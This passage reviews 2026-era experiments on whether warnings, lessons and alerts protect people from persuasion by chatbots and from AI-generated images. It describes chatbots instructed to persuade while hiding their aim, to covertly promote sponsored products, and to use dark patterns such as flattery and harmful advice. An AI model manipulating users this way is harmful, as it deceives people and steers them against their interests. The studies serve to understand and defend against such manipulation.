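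Another experiment produced much more impressive figures. In *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect*, Chen and Chiu (2026) gave each of 378 adults in Taiwan 15 to 20 minutes of material on manipulation tactics, how AI works, fact-checking or, for comparison, travel. The lesson on tactics covered fear appeals, false urgency and excessive promises. People who took it did best on an identification test, scoring 11.6 percentage points higher than those who had learned how AI works and 6.8 points higher than those who had learned fact-checking.

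It is unclear what this test measured. It used three AI-written messages and three human-written ones, and one of Chen and Chiu's aims was to find out whether people could tell AI-generated health information from human-written. A high score therefore seems to mean correctly identifying whether AI or a person wrote each message. Knowing about false urgency seems unlikely to help with that, because the researchers had matched the persuasive strategies in the AI and human versions. All the messages they describe were false, and they did not measure whether the lesson made participants believe them less. The experiment suggests that people can learn something from a short lesson on tactics, but not that the lesson protects them.

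### The pooled evidence

In 2026, the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body based in Switzerland, published a meta-analysis of experiments on AI-generated misinformation. The meta-analysis covers 60 effects from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*. Participants in more recent studies found AI-written misinformation more credible than those in earlier studies did, but found AI-generated images and video less credible.

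Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), two of the panel's scientists, explain this trend on its behalf in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*. They argue that crude fakes, such as people with seven fingers, have made the public suspicious of pictures, while better models have made false text more convincing. The trend comes from comparing studies that may also have differed in their topics and participants. If it is real, it is a reason for programmes to spend more time on text.

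Valenzuela and Herasimenka also write that people now often find false AI-generated text more credible than the truth. The participants in Guo and colleagues' experiment did better than that, even without a lesson.

In the meta-analysis, labels reduced credibility slightly on average, but the results varied too much to rely on. The most consistent measure was "preventive corrective information", which people receive before they see the misinformation. It included brief explanations of how AI systems generate content, reminders that these systems make errors, and prompts to think about accuracy. This is closer to Spearing and colleagues' source warning than to teaching persuasion techniques, so the result does not show that lessons on fearmongering or false dilemmas work.

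Preventive information reduced the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. If half of all readers would otherwise find a false article credible, and their ratings follow a bell curve, the smaller effect would reduce that share to about 43% and the larger to about 33%.

Readers who find an article less credible may still be persuaded by it. In Spearing and colleagues' experiments, a similar explanation of AI's weaknesses lowered trust in AI but did not significantly reduce agreement with the article.

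Lower credibility also doesn't necessarily mean better discernment, because the range describes only how people judged misinformation. If preventive information lowered belief in true articles by the same amount, then at the top of the range, only 66% of readers would believe a true article that 80% would otherwise believe. The explainer videos that Tulin and colleagues tested may have had this kind of effect. A general loss of trust could be harmful with AI-written text, because much of it is accurate.

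## Does it make people harder for a chatbot to persuade?

Warnings have worked better before conversations with chatbots than before AI-written articles. Two independent teams found that people warned that a chatbot was, or might be, trying to persuade them changed their political opinions about half as much as people who weren't warned. But a similar warning had little effect on shoppers, and the trials of lessons on how AI persuades have been small. Warnings can also make people resist a chatbot that is telling the truth.

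### A warning before a political conversation

In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand tested the four-sentence warning from the housing experiment on other political subjects. Each of 1,216 Americans talked to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 questions, such as whether murderers should face the death penalty. As before, people answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model usually argued against their starting view. One group read the general warning, and another read the more specific version, which also named the answer the AI would argue for.

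The general warning reduced the shift in opinion by 3.23 points (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 6.51) and the more specific one by 3.50 points (0.06 to 6.93), so naming the model's goal made no detectable difference. In the housing experiment, where the outcome was the average of five answers including the donation, the general warning made a difference of 1.81 points (0.74 to 2.89). These results are encouraging for teachers, who cannot know a chatbot's instructions but can tell pupils that it may have been instructed to persuade.

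The housing experiment also had GPT-4.1 rely on facts with some participants and on emotion with others. It would be useful to know whether the warning protects people equally against both, since chatbots are most persuasive when they supply many facts. A test found no sign that the warning's effect varied across the two kinds of appeal or the 15 later topics. But the second experiment had only about 27 people for each combination of topic and warning, so the test could have missed quite large differences.

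Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.83 points more among people who had read a warning than among those who had not, a difference that could easily be chance. That is reassuring, but participants rated AI in general, and none talked to a chatbot meant to give a balanced answer. The experiments therefore cannot show whether people who had read the warning would also discount good advice.

### Half of the persuasion, or two points?

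Orchinik and Rand report a pooled reduction of 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). They also report a pooled reduction of 2.06 points (0.73 to 3.40), and an average shift of 8.42 points among people who had no warning. These figures seem inconsistent, because 2.06 is only about a quarter of 8.42.

Both reductions come from the same 32 comparisons of warned and unwarned people. To get the figure in points, the researchers averaged the reductions across the comparisons. To get the percentage, they first divided each reduction by the shift in that comparison's unwarned group. Both averages give more weight to more precise estimates, but an estimate that is precise in points may not be precise as a percentage.

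Suppose a warning halves persuasion on two topics, from 4 points to 2 on one and from 16 points to 8 on the other. The warning has removed 50% of the persuasion however the topics are weighted. But if the topic with the smaller shift gets 90% of the weight, the pooled reduction is 2.6 points. Dividing that by the unweighted average shift of 10 points would wrongly suggest that the warning had removed only 26% of the persuasion.

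Something similar probably happened here. Each comparison in the housing experiment involved about a thousand people, and each in the later one about 54, so the pooled estimate of 2.06 points is close to the housing result. The average shift of 8.42 points is very uncertain (0.50 to 16.34) because persuasion varied widely between topics and studies. If warnings remove a similar proportion of persuasion across topics, the percentage is the better guide to how much they remove. To judge how much a warning changes people's final opinions, the better guide is the difference in points, which is small at about two on a 100-point scale.

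The percentage may be somewhat too high or too low. If an unwarned group happens to shift a lot, the warning looks more effective, and the calculation also treats that comparison as more precise, which pushes the average up. But the chatbot usually argued against people's starting views, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one next time anyway. Some of the 8.42 points is therefore not persuasion, and the warning may have removed a larger share of the actual persuasion than the percentage suggests.

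### What Article 50 leaves out

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared a warning of persuasive intent with a plain AI label. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra. The researchers chose policies on which Hackenburg and colleagues had found chatbots especially persuasive. They also reused that team's most effective instructions, which told the model to argue from facts and hide its goal. They presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign for the policy.

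One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card with the EU's badge for AI-generated content before the chat and a banner throughout it. A third group saw the same card and banner with an added statement that the chatbot had instructions to change the person's opinion. This group's card also included the position the chatbot would argue for, its instructions in quotation, and a disclosure that it had been told to hide its aim.

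Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points with the intent warning. After statistical adjustment, the label and no-notice groups differed by 0.06 points, and the data rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label gave people little new information, because at least 98% of every group knew they had talked to an AI. AI labels on fixed text have done just as little to reduce persuasion.

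The intent warning reduced the shift by 6.77 points compared with no notice (95% confidence interval 4.36 to 9.19), a reduction of between about a third and three quarters. All participants knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot, so they seem to have needed a more explicit statement of its purpose. The warning combined several pieces of information, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

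Participants who saw the intent warning said they had argued back more in their heads and rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, but they were not noticeably angrier. This fits reactance less well than it fits Wood and Quinn's view that forewarning works by making people counterargue. However, participants answered these questions after giving their final opinions, so those whose views had not changed may have concluded that they must have argued back.

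Article 50 of the EU AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, a few days after the experiment ended. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, it requires providers of chatbots to ensure users know they are dealing with an AI system. A notice like the experiment's AI label meets that requirement, but the label left the chatbot as persuasive as before. The rule therefore appears to do almost nothing to protect people from persuasion by a chatbot they already recognise as one. It may still stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a person, and the experiment did not test labels on content in social media feeds, where readers may not know that AI was involved.

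The researchers suggest adding a requirement to disclose a chatbot's purpose and instructions. They point to the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors but do not cover chatbots. Their evidence supports the idea, but it comes from one model, British participants and policies on which people were easy to persuade.

### When the chatbot is selling something

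Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found that a warning about commercial promotion gave much less protection. They asked 2,012 Americans who read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, and the participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored".

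| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of a search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Promoted by the chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Promoted, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Promoted by a chatbot told to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is an average across people. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias.

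The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that could be due to chance. The published standard errors suggest a reduction of 12 or 13 points at most. Sponsored books were chosen 34 points more often when the chatbot promoted them than when it described them neutrally, so even a reduction of that size would remove little more than a third of the effect of promotion. The comparison is also less reliable because the researchers recruited the two groups about three weeks apart.

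These shoppers had little reason to resist. The sponsored books were a random selection, so a reader who took the chatbot's suggestion was no worse off on average. Little is at stake in choosing a novel, and Wood and Quinn found that forewarning had the weakest effect when stakes were low. People also expect shops to promote products.

The labels may also have drawn attention to the wrong books. The chatbots seem to have persuaded people most effectively by raising doubts about the unsponsored books and describing them flatly, and a "Sponsored" label does not reveal either tactic.

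After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, even among people who had seen the warning and labels. Some of these people had evidently not understood what the labels meant for the advice they were getting.

### Playing the part of a language model

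Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a lesson called LLMimic, which takes about 15 minutes. The learner plays the part of a language model and goes through three stages of its training:

1. In pretraining, the learner predicts the next word of a text. Some examples contain manipulative language or stereotypes, such as the assumption that a nurse is a woman, to show how a model picks these up.
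2. In supervised fine-tuning, the learner answers questions by imitating sample answers. One task is to produce persuasive messages about losing weight, using appeals to logic and credibility.
3. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the learner picks the better of two acceptable replies, guided by a "reward model" that scores them. This stage shows how models persuade with emotion and personal details.

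After each choice, an error or reward score changes and the learner reads a short explanation. An AI tutor answers questions. The lesson therefore teaches both how models work and persuasion techniques, and its effects could come from either.

The experiment had 274 American participants. Some took the lesson, while the rest watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each then talked to one of three chatbots built on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money without naming a particular cause, and one recommended "featured" hotels in New York. The researchers counted people as persuaded if they agreed to pay anything or chose the target hotel.

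| Chatbot | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity appeal | 75.9% | 69.2% |
| Request for money without a cause | 32.4% | 26.2% |
| Hotel recommendation | 60.0% | 44.7% |
| All three | 59.4% | 48.2% |

Fan and colleagues' main result is an odds ratio of 0.58. The odds of being persuaded (the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded) were about 1.46 for the video group as a whole. Multiplying 1.46 by 0.58 gives odds of 0.85, or about 46 people persuaded in every 100.

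The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.35 to 0.96, or from 0.34 to 0.99 in a model that accounts for which chatbot people met. Both upper limits are close to 1, which would mean no effect. The result is statistically significant only after adjusting for participants' backgrounds, as a simple comparison of the overall percentages gives a p value of about 0.06. The effect is not significant for any of the three chatbots alone. The final analysis did not include 195 of the 469 people who began the study. Participants also knew that no real money would change hands.

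People who took the lesson rated their AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 for those who watched the video. These were self-ratings, not test scores. The largest gain was in how well they thought they could explain AI training. Their ratings of whether they notice AI influencing their decisions, and whether they can prevent it, hardly changed.

Fan and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to test whether higher literacy explained the lower rate of persuasion. The lesson raised literacy, but people with higher scores were no harder to persuade (p = 0.72). Trust in AI did not explain the result either. The lesson may have worked as a forewarning, by reminding people just before the chat that AI can manipulate, or the difference may be partly luck. Either way, programmes should not treat higher self-rated AI literacy as evidence that pupils have become harder to persuade.

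### Lessons beforehand and alerts during the chat

Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, came closer to testing the teaching of techniques alone. They studied dark patterns, designs that steer people against their own interests. 150 Americans used GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation on social media. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to use each of five dark patterns twice: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in unrequested topics and giving harmful advice. Each time, participants chose whether to follow the chatbot's recommendation.

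Two groups of 30 read a briefing on the five patterns before they started, and one of these groups also wrote an example of its own. Two more groups had no briefing but saw an animated dog beside the chat. When a separate AI model flagged a possible dark pattern, the dog barked, named the pattern and asked a question about the exchange. One of these two groups could dismiss the question, while the other had to type a reply.

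| Help | Manipulative recommendations followed | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alerts that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alerts that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the dismissable alerts significantly changed how often people followed the recommendations. The clearest example was a choice between two real hotels, in which the chatbot recommended the one with lower ratings and a higher price. Half of the people without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who had dismissable alerts.

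The results for the briefings are inconclusive. Each briefing group had only 30 people, and its difference from the no-help group fell just short of significance (p = 0.073). The two groups had almost the same result, and treating them as one group of 60 gives a difference of 12 percentage points from no help. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests this would be significant (p ≈ 0.004), but nobody planned that analysis, so it is only a reason to run a larger experiment. The briefing groups also did not differ significantly from the dismissable-alert group.

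The alerts may have led people to reject sound recommendations. People in the dismissable-alert group saw about four alerts in response to messages that the researchers had not scripted as manipulative. The main measure cannot show whether the alerts had this effect because it covers only manipulative recommendations. Some of those may also have been sensible, since a suggestion that follows a compliment can still be right.

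### Noticing and resisting

The dismissable alerts made people follow fewer manipulative recommendations, but did not make them flag more messages or afterwards report having seen more manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognition and resistance may be separate outcomes. The flagging rates are weak evidence for this, because people have little reason to flag a dark pattern that an alert has already named. But 80% of all participants flagged no manipulative messages, and even the briefings did not reliably change that.

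People can also recognise persuasion and still go along with it. Participants flagged the claim to human experience more often than any other pattern, at 14%, but they still followed 73% of the recommendations that came with it. In the bookshop, the warning and labels doubled the detection score but barely changed what people chose.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), some participants had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. They were far more likely than people who had chatted about autumn to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, by 1.55 standard deviations. Their opinions still moved 0.36 standard deviations towards the chatbot's position.

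This isn't necessarily a failure, because people can recognise that a speaker wants to persuade them and still think the speaker has a point. But a quiz that asked people to name persuasive devices would have missed the benefit of the dismissable alerts and exaggerated the benefit of the "Sponsored" labels.

### When the chatbot is right

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested how well a chatbot could correct people's beliefs. The 2,144 American participants each agreed with at least one of six economic claims that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, then had three rounds to persuade them of the economists' view.

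One group read nothing before the chat, and another read a neutral caution that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts. Others read a "light" partisan warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, or a "strong" version that added details about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who had read no warning. It fell by 0.93 points after the light warning and 0.86 after the strong one, so the warnings cut persuasion by 23% and 28%. With no warning, 34.4% of people abandoned their belief entirely, compared with 22.1% after the strong warning. People who read the strong warning also wrote more and argued more with the chatbot. Arguing back may help people resist manipulation, but it can evidently also help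 them resist a correction.

The strong warning itself used card stacking. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Both statements were true, but each group saw only the one that would put it off. A politician could use the same method to encourage supporters to ignore accurate information from a chatbot.

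The neutral caution had no detectable effect on persuasion, although it is closer to what a school might teach. Orchinik and Rand's general warning also mentioned bias, but it added that AI can have motives and that people can prompt it to manipulate. These additions may be why it worked, as Friestad and Wright's emphasis on motives would suggest. But the experiments also differed in their topics and in whether the chatbot was correcting people, so only a direct comparison could show whether the additions were the reason. Nobody has yet tested Orchinik and Rand's warning with a chatbot that is correcting a mistake.

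The LLMimic results raise the same concern. People who had taken the lesson were less likely to give to charity, and also less likely to give money to the chatbot that named no cause. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have made people more resistant to all persuasion. They see some sign of better judgement in the amounts, because donors who had taken the lesson promised more to the charity ($71.81 on average, against $62.54) and less to the other chatbot ($43.18, against $60.82). But only 11 people in each group gave to the other chatbot, and all the money was imaginary.

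Warning people about persuasive intent could also hurt honest campaigns. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the intent warning found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A health department that disclosed that its chatbot was promoting vaccination might get the same reaction.

Whether a general warning does more good than harm depends on what chatbots usually try to persuade people of. Suppose 90 of every 100 persuasive conversations move people towards the truth and 10 move them away from it, all by the same amount. A warning that halves every shift would then halve the overall benefit, but if the proportions were reversed, it would halve the overall harm.

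### What was taught, and when

| What people learned | When | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot may have instructions to persuade (Orchinik and Rand) | Just before the chat | Cut by about half |
| The chatbot is an AI (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Just before and during | None |
| The chatbot's purpose and instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | Just before and during | Cut by half |
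| AI may be biased, with no side named (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Just before | None detected |
| AI favours the party they oppose (DiGiuseppe and Robison) | Just before | Cut by 23–28% |
| The chatbot promotes certain books (Salvi and colleagues) | Before and during | Small, possibly none |
| How AI is trained and how it persuades (Fan and colleagues) | Shortly before | Lower, but only just significant |
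| Five manipulative patterns (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | Shortly before | Lower, but not significant |
| A manipulative pattern may have just appeared (Poonsiriwong and colleagues) | During | Lower |

Telling people about a chatbot's motives or loyalties has worked best at making them harder to persuade, at least in politics, and telling them what it is has worked worst. Teaching people to recognise persuasion techniques falls somewhere in between, mainly because the experiments have been too small to give a clear answer. All participants received this help in the same session as the chat, so the results do not show what a pupil would do weeks after a lesson.

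Some of the apparent resistance could be a demand effect, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Someone who reads a warning about persuasion and then answers the same question twice can guess that they should not change their answer. Two findings count against this explanation. Stating the AI's goal made the purpose of Orchinik and Rand's experiment more obvious but had no detectable extra effect, and the neutral caution about bias had no detectable effect on persuasion. But the warning did little in the bookshop, where people expected their choice to have consequences. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking for opinions days later in an apparently unrelated survey, or by having people spend their own money.

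The benefits could also fade outside experiments as people get used to the warnings. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that this may happen with an intent warning, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that computer users tune out repeated security warnings, though more slowly when the warnings change their appearance. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' own experiment, people in the dismissable-alert group saw about 13 alerts over 28 replies from the chatbot. Paid participants may put up with that for half an hour, but most people would probably turn the alerts off.

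An intent warning from the company behind a chatbot works only if the company is honest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the chatbot's actual instructions, but a dishonest company could publish harmless ones instead, so they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. A general warning from a teacher or charity does not depend on the company's honesty, which is a strong argument for teaching it.

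The damage a company could do by concealing its purpose depends on what people use the chatbot for. Velez and colleagues also tested hidden persuasion in a field experiment with 3,160 American voters. Participants used a custom-built assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each user's view of basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation about basic income.

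The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. Its users were slightly more likely than others to feel it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company could make its chatbot try harder to persuade people, but users would then be more likely to notice. Participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them more wary.

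People came to the bookshop chatbot for a recommendation, so it could promote books without first steering the conversation towards them. Even when it had instructions to hide its aim, 40.7% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% when it described the books neutrally, and very few could tell which books it was promoting. Hidden persuasion is therefore probably more dangerous when people ask a chatbot what to buy than when a company tries to insert politics into their everyday conversations.

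## Does training help people judge AI-generated images and video?

Short lessons on visible flaws often help people recognise AI-generated pictures, at least straight afterwards, but some also make people doubt real photographs. The evidence for video is weaker.

Recognising AI-generated pictures is a separate skill from seeing how they persuade, and it helps most when a picture is the only evidence for a claim. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from December 2025. After a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated image of a badly damaged bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services.

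Deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI) get most of the attention, but other misleading visuals are more common, according to *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025). *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies and found no conclusive evidence that deepfakes are more persuasive than other misinformation.

### Five short lessons compared

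In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) compared five lessons in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. One group read five hints, which covered faulty anatomy, a look that is too perfect, objects that could not work, impossible shadows or reflections, and culturally unlikely scenes. A second group read the same hints with an example picture for each, such as a man whose reflection is brushing its teeth with the wrong arm. A third group played a game that gave them 30 seconds to click on the error in each of these pictures.

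The other two lessons did not mention specific flaws. In one, people judged five real and five generated images and learned after each answer whether they were right. In the other, they read a paragraph on how AI generates images. Everyone then judged ten generated images and five real ones. After publishing their analysis plan, the researchers repeated the experiment with 600 new participants.

| Lesson | Generated images recognised: first experiment | Real images recognised: first experiment | Generated images recognised: second experiment | Real images recognised: second experiment |
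|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 68.5% | 83.3% |
| Written hints | 68.8% | 83.0% | 79.8% | 77.7% |
| Hints with example pictures | 74.3% | 80.0% | 81.1% | 83.1% |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 69.2% | 85.0% |
| How AI generates images | 64.5% | 84.0% | 71.8% | 80.2% |

In two experiments, hints with example pictures worked best, raising recognition of generated images by 13 percentage points each time. Written hints also helped in both experiments, while a game helped only in the second. Learning how AI generates images made no detectable difference, although many AI literacy programmes spend much of their time on how AI works.

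Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images, but their results do not establish this. They had decided that a difference of less than five points would count as no effect, and the first experiment could not rule out a difference of five points or more for any of the lessons. For the hints with example pictures, the result was consistent with anything from a 1-point rise in accuracy on real images to a 9-point fall. In the second experiment, the game lowered accuracy on real images by 8.5 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

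Even a small loss of accuracy on real images matters if most of the images people see are real. The averages from the first experiment suggest that the lesson with example pictures raises accuracy by 13 points on generated images and lowers it by 4 on real ones. If so, the lesson would cause more mistakes than it prevented wherever fewer than about a quarter of images were generated. In the second experiment, accuracy on real images was almost the same with this lesson as without it, which is more encouraging.

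Two weeks after the first experiment, none of the groups was significantly better at recognising generated images than people who had no lesson. After the second, the group that had seen example pictures still did better (77.5% compared with 68.9%).

Training could also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In the first experiment, people who practised with feedback were no better at recognising generated images than people who had no lesson, but they rated their confidence at 74 out of 100, compared with 68. The difference in confidence could be due to chance. But *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), which used videos from generators including Sora 2 and Veo 3, links overconfidence in telling AI-generated videos from human-made ones to a greater intention to share them.

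### Specific tips and general tips

*Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* (Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu, 2025) tested images paired with headlines, because most images online come with some text. The 1,012 American participants saw 20 true headlines with real photographs and 20 false headlines with AI-generated images, and rated their belief in each headline from 0 to 10.

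Some participants first read three specific tips: to look for abnormal details such as extra fingers, for nonsensical lettering, and for a sharp subject against a blurry background. Others read three general tips adapted from Facebook's advice on false news: to be sceptical, to notice how information makes them feel, and to check whether images are authentic.

| Tips | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines | Discernment (median d′) |
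|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.35 | 4.90 | 0.25 |
| General | 3.84 | 4.42 | 0.30 |
| Specific | 3.62 | 4.40 | 0.40 |

The specific tips significantly improved people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, but the general tips did not. Both kinds also made people more sceptical of true headlines, lowering their belief by about half a point.

The experiment probably makes the specific tips look more effective than they are. Every false headline had a generated image and every true one had a real photograph, so participants could do well by spotting the generated images and ignoring the headlines. Outside the experiment, the specific tips would mislead people about a true story with a generated illustration and would not help them judge a false story with an old photograph.

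### A half-hour lesson for intelligence analysts

Kamali and colleagues tested a longer lesson on 32 US government intelligence analysts. An expert spent 30 minutes showing them 50 generated images and 7 real ones, and pointed out the same five kinds of flaws that Geissler and colleagues had used. The analysts judged 40 images before the lesson and 40 different ones afterwards.

One set of images might have been easier than the other, as may have happened in the first Indian study of Bad News, so the researchers used counterbalancing. They randomly assigned each analyst to see either set A before the lesson and set B after it, or the reverse. This lets us compare how well untrained and trained analysts did on the same images.

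Kamali and colleagues report that the lesson raised accuracy by 9 percentage points from 72%, mainly because accuracy on real images rose by 14 points, but neither figure measures the lesson's effect. The averages below come from their published regression.

| Images | Accuracy before the lesson | Accuracy after the lesson | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 72% | 78% | +6 points |
| Set B | 68% | 73% | +5 points |

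Trained analysts did about 5.5 points better than untrained ones on the same images. The 9-point figure is the difference between two improvements. Analysts who went from set B to set A improved by 10 points, and those who went from A to B improved by 1 point. Both groups had the lesson, so subtracting one improvement from the other cancels out its effect and leaves mainly the difference in difficulty between the two sets, counted twice.

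By the same method, Kamali and colleagues estimate that the lesson raised accuracy on portraits by 39.8 points from 69.3%, which is impossible because it would take accuracy above 100%.

Comparing the same images before and after the lesson shows a gain of about 8 points on generated images and 3 on real ones, so the improvement came mostly from generated images, contrary to what the researchers conclude. Their separate signal detection analysis, which does not have this problem, found a clear gain in discernment (d′ rose by 0.36, p = 0.003) and a small shift, possibly due to chance, towards calling images AI-generated. The lesson still looks useful, and there is no clear sign that it made the analysts too suspicious.

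Practice could explain some of the gain. Every analyst had judged 40 images before the lesson, and people may get better at a task just by doing it. Counterbalancing controls for differences between the sets of images, but not for practice. The effect of practice was probably small, because the analysts weren't told after each answer whether they were right. To rule it out, the researchers would have needed another group that took both tests with an unrelated talk in place of the lesson.

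### When real faces start to look fake

*A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, by Chen, Seo and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence that artefact training can spread suspicion. Its 237 American participants judged 32 faces in each of three rounds, with a lesson between rounds. One group learned about flaws in accessories, skin texture and backgrounds. A second saw generated faces next to real faces of the kind used to create them, and a third had both lessons.

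Across all three groups, accuracy on generated faces rose from 52% to 71% after the first lesson and was 70% after the second. Accuracy on real faces fell from 64% to 59% and then to 57%. After the first lesson, people were better at telling the two apart (the group averages imply that d′ roughly doubled, from about 0.4 to 0.8), but they were also more likely to call any face fake.

The second lesson did the most harm to people who studied only flaws, whose accuracy on real faces fell from 59% to 54%, close to guessing. Among those in this group who had done well in the first round, accuracy on real faces fell from 76% to 54% by the third. High scorers tend to do worse when retested, but their accuracy in the other two groups fell only to about 70%.

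Chen and colleagues suggest that this happened because the lesson on flaws contained no real faces, so its students never learned how odd a real face can look. The lesson for the intelligence analysts did include real photographs, some with flaws caused by compression or poor focus, and the expert warned the analysts not to rely on any single sign. In Geissler and colleagues' experiments, only the practice with feedback included real photographs, and that group had the highest accuracy on real images both times, though by small margins. The lessons also differed in other ways, so these results don't prove that including real photographs helps. But a teacher can easily add some that show strange shadows or hidden fingers.

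### Weaker results, especially for video

Some lessons have had little or no effect. Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025), in *The Short-Term Impact of an On-Site Literacy Intervention on Discerning Deepfake Videos*, tested 1,361 people in Switzerland on ten-second clips after giving some of them a brief lesson. People struggled to identify the high-quality deepfakes, and the lesson had no direct effect, though its influence depended on people's media literacy and experience with deepfakes. The clips may have been hard to inspect because viewers see each frame only briefly, whereas they can study a still picture for as long as they like.

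Huang and Hu (2025) had better results in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*. They gave Americans a warning about deepfakes, "technique tips", or both, as text, an infographic or a video. The tips were artefact training, which taught people to identify deepfakes but not persuasive techniques. They improved detection and made people feel more capable. A week later, accuracy was still high "across the board", though confidence had fallen in some groups. If accuracy was also high among people who received no tips, the result is weak evidence that the tips had a lasting effect.

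*Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and Bunce, 2025) describes a lesson on signs such as missing teeth and blurred edges around hair. After the lesson, people with ordinary face-recognition skills were right 51% of the time, according to ScienceAlert, about the same as guessing. People with exceptional skills were right 64% of the time.

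### Why visual signs go out of date

Training people to spot artefacts becomes less useful over time because developers try to remove these flaws. Amy Dawel, a psychologist at the Australian National University, says in AIhub's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) that fraudsters may also avoid pictures with obvious flaws. This is easy to do. If half of a generator's pictures had a visible flaw, someone who made ten would have a 99.9% chance of getting at least one without it.

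*From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the signs of AI generation differ between generators, based on an inspection of 100 faces from each of five. Among faces with earrings, more than half of those from the three older generators had mismatched pairs, but none of those from GPT-5 did. Abnormal teeth appeared in faces from all three older generators but from neither of the two newer ones. More than half of the newer generators' faces instead looked too perfect.

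The researchers then tested 524 people, each on faces from one generator. Participants received either a general lesson on all five generators or a specific lesson on the one that made their test images. The results below are for judging one image at a time.

| Generator (year) | Accuracy before the lesson | Change after the general lesson | Change after the specific lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 57% | +11.1 points | +10.4 points |
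| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65% | +6.7 points | +14.1 points |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 72% | +4.5 points | +13.3 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 89% | −6.8 points | +8.0 points |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 78% | +0.6 points | +11.9 points |

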